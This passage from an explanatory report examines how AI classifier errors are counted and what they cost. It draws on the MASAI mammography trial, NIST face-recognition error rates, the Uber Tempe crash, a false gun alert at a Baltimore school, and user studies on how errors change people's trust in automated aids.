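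The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer diagnosed between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been noticed within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, when they were larger, and finding these early is the purpose of screening. Others might never have made the woman ill, so finding them led to treatment she didn't need. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive. The other 23 were still confined to where they had started, though about half of those were high-grade. This suggests that many of the extra cancers were worth finding, but only longer follow-up can show how many.

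Slow-growing tumours can also inflate the sensitivity figures. Gommers and colleagues calculate sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers detected at screening by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 in the AI group. A slow-growing tumour counts as a success if the radiologist finds it, but not as a miss if the radiologist overlooks it and it causes no symptoms for two years, because nobody knows about it. If the only extra cancers found with AI support had been the 11 or so that would otherwise have surfaced as interval cancers, sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to about 77%, not to 80.5%.

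Accuracy would not have shown the difference between the groups. Adding the false alarms to the interval cancers gives about 854 errors in the AI group and 858 in the other group, so both had an accuracy of 98.4%. About nine in ten of these errors were false alarms, and their number hardly differed between the groups.

MASAI compared two ways of organising radiologists' work. Transpara never decided by itself whether to recall a woman, so the trial doesn't show whether it is more accurate than a radiologist. The trial also introduced several changes at once. Radiologists saw a risk score and marks on some images, and most mammograms had one reader instead of two. Radiologists could have found the extra cancers because of the marks, because they paid closer attention to mammograms with high scores, or both.

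This design has the advantage of including the radiologists' reactions to the program. Some may have been less careful when they saw a low score, and the totals include any cancers they missed as a result. But the result applies only to one version of one program, used in a country where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A hospital where one radiologist reads each mammogram has no second readings to eliminate, and would need its own evidence about detection.

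### One face against one, and one against millions

The facial examiners in the previous section mostly judged pairs of photographs. A program does the same in one-to-one matching, for example when a passport gate compares a traveller's face with the picture in the passport. In one-to-many matching, it compares one photograph with everybody in a database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, defines separate error rates for the two tasks:

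- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of one-to-one comparisons between different people in which the similarity score reaches the threshold.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of database searches for people who are not in the database that still return somebody at or above the threshold.
- The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people who are in the database that fail to return them at or above the threshold.

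A search gives the program one chance of a false match for each person in the database. If it makes N separate comparisons and their errors are independent, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

and the expected number of false matches is N × FMR. For its one-to-one comparisons between demographic groups, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each program's threshold so that the false match rate is 0.00003, or three in 100,000. At a passport gate, that is a low rate. The table shows what it would mean in a search for somebody who isn't in the database.

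| People in the database | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 30 | almost 100% |

A system with 12 million people would need a false match rate of about one in 12 billion to return a false match in only one of every 1,000 such searches. Large databases therefore need a much stricter threshold, which makes the program miss more of the people who are in them. The formula is approximate, because NIST measured the rate on pairs of the same sex, age group and region of birth, who are easier to confuse than two people picked at random. NIST also warns that some programs don't search by comparing against each person separately, so their error rates have to be measured directly.

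The best programs do very well on NIST's one-to-many test. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that a program from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people at an FPIR of 0.001. Newer programs may be better still. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier, claims first place in most of NIST's latest scenarios, including searches of a database of 12 million people. It also says its program made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry when matching visa photographs with border photographs, but neither this figure nor the ranking shows how many errors remain.

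Even NEC's error rates would produce mostly false alarms if few of the people scanned were on the watchlist. Suppose a railway station scans 100,000 passers-by a day and ten of them are on the list. At an FPIR of 0.001, about 100 people who weren't on the list would set off an alarm, along with practically all of the ten who were. More than 90% of the alarms would be false, although the system would classify about 99.9% of the people it scanned correctly. Accuracy in a real station would be lower, because the subjects aren't posing and the light is often bad.

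### Differences between groups

NIST's demographic test searched a database of about 350,000 adults photographed at border crossings, using region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. In one example from its guide to the results, the false positive rate is about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. In another example, the rate is no more than three times that of Eastern European women. Face recognition therefore does not have to produce differences as large as those in the first example.

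NIST warns that these ratios depend partly on who is in the database. The database contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If most false matches are between women from the same region, an East Asian woman has about 3.4 times as many chances of a false match as an Eastern European woman, and a West African woman has about 0.4 times as many. Adjusting for this lowers the East Asian ratio from 200 to about 60 and raises the West African ratio from 19 to about 50. The correction is rough, but it shows that the raw ratios overstate how easily the program confuses East Asian women and understate it for West African women.

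Better cameras would do little to reduce false matches. NIST explains that misses depend strongly on image quality, such as poor lighting of dark skin, but that false matches also occur in excellent photographs because the faces are similar. A shortage of training images from one group can make a program give that group's faces higher similarity scores. A deployed system usually applies the same threshold to everybody because it cannot adjust the threshold to the person pictured.

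NIST cites the case of Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain whose face recognition system produced thousands of false matches, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. In December 2023, the commission banned the company from using such systems for five years. These false positives mattered most to the people wrongly matched, because a shop may throw out or detain someone it takes for a person on its list. Average accuracy would probably not have revealed the problem. If the cameras had scanned ten million faces, for example, 5,000 false matches would have been an error rate of 0.05%.

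### What a human reviewer can correct

Police investigations usually rely on a person to catch false matches. NIST distinguishes this use from automated uses such as boarding an aircraft, where staff seldom intervene and the threshold has to keep false matches rare. For investigations, it also ranks programs without a threshold, by whether the right person appears near the top of the candidate list.

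Without a threshold, the program returns its most similar candidates even when the person sought isn't in the database. Everyone on the list is then innocent, and the reviewer is the only safeguard. The reviewer's task gets harder as the database grows, because the closest of 12 million strangers will look more like the suspect than the closest of 1,000. As described in the previous section, even super-recognisers were right only 76% of the time when they had to choose from a list.

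A reviewer can't decide whether there is a match from the program's score alone. NIST warns that a similarity score is not the probability of a match. Developers also use different scales, so 0.9 from one program doesn't mean the same as 0.9 from another.

### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On 18 March 2018, a test car with an automated driving system developed by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how the system had classified her. This table summarises the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

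| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
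| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from what objects with that label usually do. Each time the label changed, the system discarded the previous positions. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object that wasn't moving.

A stable label might not have saved her. When the system briefly kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle", it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

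The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 miles per hour. That was early enough to stop, since the strongest braking the system allowed would have taken about 28 metres, plus the distance covered while the brakes took hold. The system identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car had about 22 metres left.

The system then did nothing for another second. Uber had programmed this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During the delay, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system didn't warn the operator that the delay had begun. It also wasn't designed to use maximum braking to make a collision less severe when such braking could no longer prevent it. Uber had thus reduced the harm from false alarms by accepting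 a greater risk from late or missed detections, on the assumption that a person would deal with them.

The operator was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. It also blamed Uber for doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The pedestrian's death therefore can't be attributed to the classifier alone.

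For the category "pedestrian", the error was a false negative, and a woman who had never agreed to take part in the test died as a result. Average accuracy would not have revealed the danger, because it counts six wrong labels as six errors whether they are the same or different, and it doesn't record what the car does when a label changes. A flip rate measured on video could have shown that the labels were unstable, but an engineer would also have had to know that every change erased the object's history. Uber later changed the system so that it keeps the history when the label changes and brakes hard even when braking can only soften an impact.

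### A weapon alert at a school

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a weapon detector at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who had been holding a bag of crisps. The detector, made by Omnilert, searches school camera images for objects that look like guns. School safety staff are supposed to review each alert, then either cancel it or confirm it and notify the police.

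The review worked, but the police came anyway. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

- 7:04 p.m.: the system issued the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06: three reviewers, one of them from the county police, examined the alert and cancelled it.
- 7:17: the school's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
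- 7:23: the first officer arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Allen told WMAR-2 News that about eight police cars arrived and officers pointed their guns at him (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

The principal hadn't seen the cancellation. The Baltimore Banner, a local news organisation, reported the findings of Maryland's Inspector General for Education on the incident. Fifteen people had received the alert. The principal opened it from a text message and enlarged the video. The investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone screen could miss the message cancelling the alert. They recommended that everybody use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts.

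Accounts of the classifier's mistake differ. A company spokesperson said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image had made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand, not the bag, had set off the alert. Either way, the alert was a false positive, and Allen suffered most of the harm. A month later, he was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had apprehended him.

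Allen is black, and his grandfather suspects racial bias. The inspector general found none, reasoning that the software considers only moving objects and not a person's race. This is weak evidence, because a program that receives no information about race can still make more mistakes with one group than with another, as the face recognition programs in NIST's test do. Checking for bias would require comparing how often the detector raises false alerts about students of different races. Bias could also affect how people respond to an alert, and the grandfather questions whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

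Average accuracy would have been almost useless as a warning of false alerts, because a camera network produces so many pictures. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras. If a detector checked one picture per second from each and raised a false alert for one harmless picture in a million, it would be 99.9999% accurate on harmless pictures and still raise about 820 false alerts a day. The real system has raised far fewer alerts, thousands in total since 2023. Fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police, so staff usually had to dismiss an alert. The district says the system has also provided information that helped prevent bad outcomes.

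### Incidents without a count of uses

These cases show how a wrong label can lead to harm, but not how often it does. Calculating the rate requires the number of uses as well as the number of incidents. The thousands of false matches at Rite Aid could be a high or low rate, depending on how many faces the cameras scanned.

Even when the number of uses is known, a single incident gives only a very rough estimate of the incident rate. Suppose a fleet of automated cars has one fatal crash in a million miles. The 95% interval for its true rate runs from about one crash in 40 million miles to one in 180,000. Similarly, a system with no incidents in 1,000 uses could still have a true rate as high as about three in 1,000.

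Comparing a classifier's incidents with people's errors is harder still, because many human errors leave no record. A weapon detector can record every alert, but a security guard who briefly mistakes a phone for a gun may leave no trace. Signs of cancer missed at screening can also go uncounted unless someone reviews the original mammograms. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) describes 119 interval cancers from a Swiss screening programme. Radiologists who reviewed the original mammograms found visible signs of cancer in 37 of them (31%). Not all 37 were necessarily mistakes at the time, because the radiologists were looking at mammograms of women who had since developed cancer, which makes faint signs easier to notice.

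Classifiers also make errors that go unrecorded. If the detector in Baltimore County overlooks a gun that nobody fires or finds, there is no alert to investigate, so the number of alerts can't be used to measure the detector's sensitivity. The district could estimate sensitivity by having people carry replica guns past the cameras when the schools are empty. It could then show the same video to security guards and count how many of the guns they notice. The MASAI researchers could compare misses because they followed the women in both groups for two years, including those whom the radiologists had cleared.

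## User studies: how errors change trust

How much trust a classifier deserves depends on how often it is right on the inputs its users give it, but people can trust it more or less than it deserves. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes both mistakes. The crew of a cruise ship failed to step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. At some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of using them.

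Some experiments ask people how much they trust a system or how accurate they think it is. Others measure reliance, meaning whether people follow the system's answers, pay to use it or choose it over an alternative.

### Losing confidence after mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Their algorithms were statistical forecasting models, not classifiers. In one experiment, 361 people played business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done. Before the ten forecasts that counted, some watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true result each time, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus on their own forecasts or the model's. The bonus was $1 for each forecast that came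 close enough.

In five experiments with 2,367 people in total, those who had seen a model make forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform them. The model beat the human forecasters in every experiment, so the loss of trust was unwarranted and cost participants money. Nobody can predict a student's exact rank, so participants probably saw the model miss many times, and the experiments don't show how a single error affects trust.

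Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found a similar imbalance with a fault-diagnosis aid, whose failures affected trust more than its correct recommendations did. Some imbalance is reasonable, because a single error can be much stronger evidence about an aid's accuracy than a single success. If a user is trying to judge whether an aid is right 95% or 85% of the time, a correct answer is only 1.12 times as likely from the better aid, while a wrong answer is three times as likely from the worse one.

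Trust can also recover. In an exploratory analysis, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that people's trust generally rose as they saw an AI system perform well. If they had followed the system and done worse as a result, their trust fell on the next task, and they then made more errors themselves.

### Stated and observed accuracy

Users often know a classifier's test score before they see it work. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied how much that score affects people's trust once they have seen the model work for themselves. Participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. The main measure was the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements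 in which the participant switched to the model's answer.

In the first experiment, 1,994 people used models with a stated accuracy of 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or with no stated accuracy. All the models made identical predictions. Halfway through the 40 tasks, participants learned that the model had been right on 80% of the first 20. Before this feedback, people switched to the model's prediction more often when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switching before the feedback and 1.4% afterwards.

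That drop may have been too large. The stated accuracies came from tests on 500 people, while the feedback covered only 20 predictions. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer of 20 predictions right about 13% of the time, so users had little reason to discard the 90% figure unless the new cases differed from the old ones.

In a second experiment with 757 people, the model's observed accuracy was only 55%, and its stated accuracy (60% or 90%) no longer made a significant difference. Participants were right to doubt the stated 90%, since a model with that accuracy would do this badly on 20 cases less than once in 10,000 tries.

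Participants never learned which individual predictions were wrong, so the experiments isolate the effect of the error rate. Measuring any effect of the kind of error would require a different design.

### Errors on easy cases

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people look for targets with an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. Misses on easy trials made people trust the aid less and disagree with it more, including on the difficult trials, where they most needed help.

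Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, held accuracy fixed and changed only which cases the classifier got wrong. Participants read 30 sentences, each labelled as describing either a laptop or a jacket, and marked whether they agreed with the label. Ten sentences were easy, ten were difficult and ten were practically impossible, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one". Three invented classifiers each made eight mistakes, for an accuracy of 73%, but each made them in a different group of sentences. Forty-five people judged each classifier.

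| Where the eight mistakes were | Accuracy people estimated | Labels people agreed with, all 30 sentences | Labels people agreed with, the ten affected sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 66% | 64% | 21% |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 79% | 58% |
| Impossible sentences | 78% | 86% | 67% |

The estimates differed by 12 points between classifiers with the same accuracy, perhaps because people caught nearly all the easy mistakes but accepted well over half of the mistakes on impossible sentences (last column). Only two of the ten affected sentences had the right label, so someone who caught every mistake would have agreed with 20% of those labels.

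The experiment is weak evidence that people lose more trust over an easy mistake than over a hard one they notice. Those who saw the easy mistakes estimated an accuracy of 66%, close to the 64% of labels they agreed with, so they seem to have only counted the errors they noticed. Participants also didn't know whether a person or a machine had chosen the labels.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool made obvious errors in one, three or five of the attempts, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used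 the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

More errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But people bid nearly the same after easy errors ($0.23) as after hard ones ($0.25), and the difference wasn't significant. The margin of error still allows for a difference of about three cents, as large as the effect of going from one error to three. In a questionnaire, easy errors did lower people's expectations of AI slightly more than hard ones. They also lowered bids among people who seldom read or watch anything about AI, when the tool had failed five times.

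Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind odd errors as long as they can tell where to expect them. The ten diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, so people could easily see where the tool failed. A calculator is also very unlike a person, but its users know what it can do. The researchers propose testing this idea with errors that follow no visible pattern.

In an experiment with a real chatbot, the kind of error did affect reliance. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, used Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They paired conversations in which Dewey had given equally useless answers to the same question, but one mistake was more understandable than the other. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or advice on baby food.

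About 450 parents or expectant parents saw the understandable mistakes and about 450 saw the strange ones. Trust fell 75% more after the strange mistakes than after the understandable ones. When offered a link to either the Dewey chatbot or some parenting articles, 49% chose the chatbot after understandable mistakes and 39% after strange ones. Only about 15 people (3.3%) in the first group and six (1.3%) in the second went on to use Dewey, so the choice of link is much firmer evidence than later use. Parents rated most of Dewey's answers very useful, so those who turned away had drawn too strong a conclusion from a few bad examples.

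### Judging a machine by human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux attribute such reactions to what they call human projection, the assumption that whatever is hard for a person is also hard for a machine. On that assumption, a machine that fails an easy task must have little ability, and one that succeeds at a hard task must have a lot.

An invented example shows when this reasoning works. Suppose a user thinks an aid is equally likely to be strong or weak. If a strong aid is right with probability s and a weak one with probability w, then after one failure

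P(strong) = (1 − s) / [(1 − s) + (1 − w)]

| | Strong aid is right | Weak aid is right | P(strong) after a failure | P(strong) after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors follow human difficulty, easy case | 99% | 80% | 5% | 55% |
| Errors follow human difficulty, hard case | 70% | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Errors unrelated to human difficulty, any case | 90% | 60% | 20% | 60% |

If the aid makes more errors on cases that people find harder, its failure on an easy case is strong evidence against it. If its errors don't follow that pattern, a user who assumes they do will judge the aid too harshly after it fails on an easy case (5% instead of 20%) and too generously after it succeeds on a hard one (70% instead of 60%).

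Dreyfuss and Raux tested people's assumptions with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5, a model from 2022, got 82% right and people got 67%, but ChatGPT was no more likely to fail on the problems that people found hard. The 911 participants who predicted its results still expected it to do worse on those problems, though their expectations fell about half as steeply with difficulty as those of 222 others who predicted a person's results. They also lost more confidence after a failure on an easier problem than on a harder one.

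Image classifiers seem to fall between the two cases in the table. They tend to do worse on pictures that people find hard, but they also miss some objects that anybody could see. Whether a failure on an easy picture indicates general weakness has to be checked for each classifier and task. It is safer to conclude only that the user can't assume the classifier will get easy cases right. If a trivial change caused the failure, the user also has reason to doubt that the classifier's test score will hold elsewhere.

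Easy mistakes may also do the least damage when a person checks every answer, because people notice them. Papenmeier's participants rejected nearly all the wrong labels on easy sentences and would have corrected them. A user who then stops relying on the aid for hard cases, as in the target-detection experiment, loses its help where it is most valuable. This reasoning doesn't apply when nobody checks the answers.

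People generalise selectively from one of a language model's answers to another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 kinds of task. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. A program trained on these judgements estimated a 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. It also predicted that a wrong answer to a basic question about colour would often lower people's confidence in the model on a complex chemistry question, while a right answer would rarely raise it.

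Users can learn a classifier's weaknesses. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested an aid for identifying birds, and one participant noticed that it usually got the main type right but could get the subtype wrong. Describing the aid's behaviour to users made them significantly more accurate on this task. But *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people kept expecting an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

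### Accepting wrong answers

The same reasoning can lead people to trust a machine too much when they see it succeed at something difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people repeatedly choose whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or an AI, and told them each time whether their choice had succeeded. Human solvers were right on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of both. After 60 rounds, participants chose whether a person or the AI would do ten more problems of each type.

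When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants gave it every problem, including the easy ones that people did better. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% did. This excess trust reduced the number of correct answers fairly little. Giving every problem to the AI would lead to about 13.2 correct answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best division of the work and 10.1 for giving every problem to people. The researchers chose the success rates to make this mistake likely, so 34% is not a typical rate.

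A model's early accuracy can affect how much people rely on it even after that accuracy changes. In a third experiment by Yin and colleagues, 1,042 people saw a model that was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 tasks. On the next 20, every model made the same predictions, 80% of which were right. People's switch fractions (how often they adopted the model's prediction when it differed from their own) still depended significantly on the accuracy they had seen earlier. The measure combines right and wrong predictions, so it doesn't show how many errors people accepted as a result.

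In Papenmeier's experiment, the average participant missed at least 4.7 of the eight wrong labels on impossible sentences. Some participants said they agreed with the label when in doubt. They could not look up the answer, so agreeing was no worse than guessing. A doctor who agrees with the classifier whenever a scan is unclear does not protect the patient from its errors. Reviewers in police face searches have a similar difficulty, because the wrong candidates resemble the suspect.

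More accurate models can make this problem worse if their successes lead people to expect too much. Vafa and colleagues compared eight language models by how well predictions of what people would expect from each model matched its actual answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored best. When wrong answers counted so heavily that a user would need to be 99% confident before relying on a model, GPT-4 scored worst. But the scores in that case ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and a program estimated people's expectations, so the reversal is suggestive at most.

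### Short tasks and small stakes

Most participants in these experiments spent a few minutes with an aid they would never use again. Papenmeier's participants took an average of 12 minutes. A radiologist who uses the same program for a year has far more chances to learn where it fails, but also more time to get used to it being right.

The stakes were also low. Yin and colleagues paid some participants an extra $0.10 for each correct prediction and found no effect on trust, but they warn that people making life-or-death decisions might behave differently. The classifiers in Papenmeier's experiment were invented, and Vafa's participants judged unnamed, hypothetical models.

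What people report can differ from what they do. In the diagram experiment, easy errors affected the questionnaire answers more clearly than the bids. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared how often people said they would use AI for a task with how often participants used it. Almost nobody said they would use it to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of participants did. Actual use differed significantly from stated use on eight of 12 easy tasks and three of 12 difficult ones. Users' survey responses are therefore poor evidence that they will check an aid's easy answers themselves.
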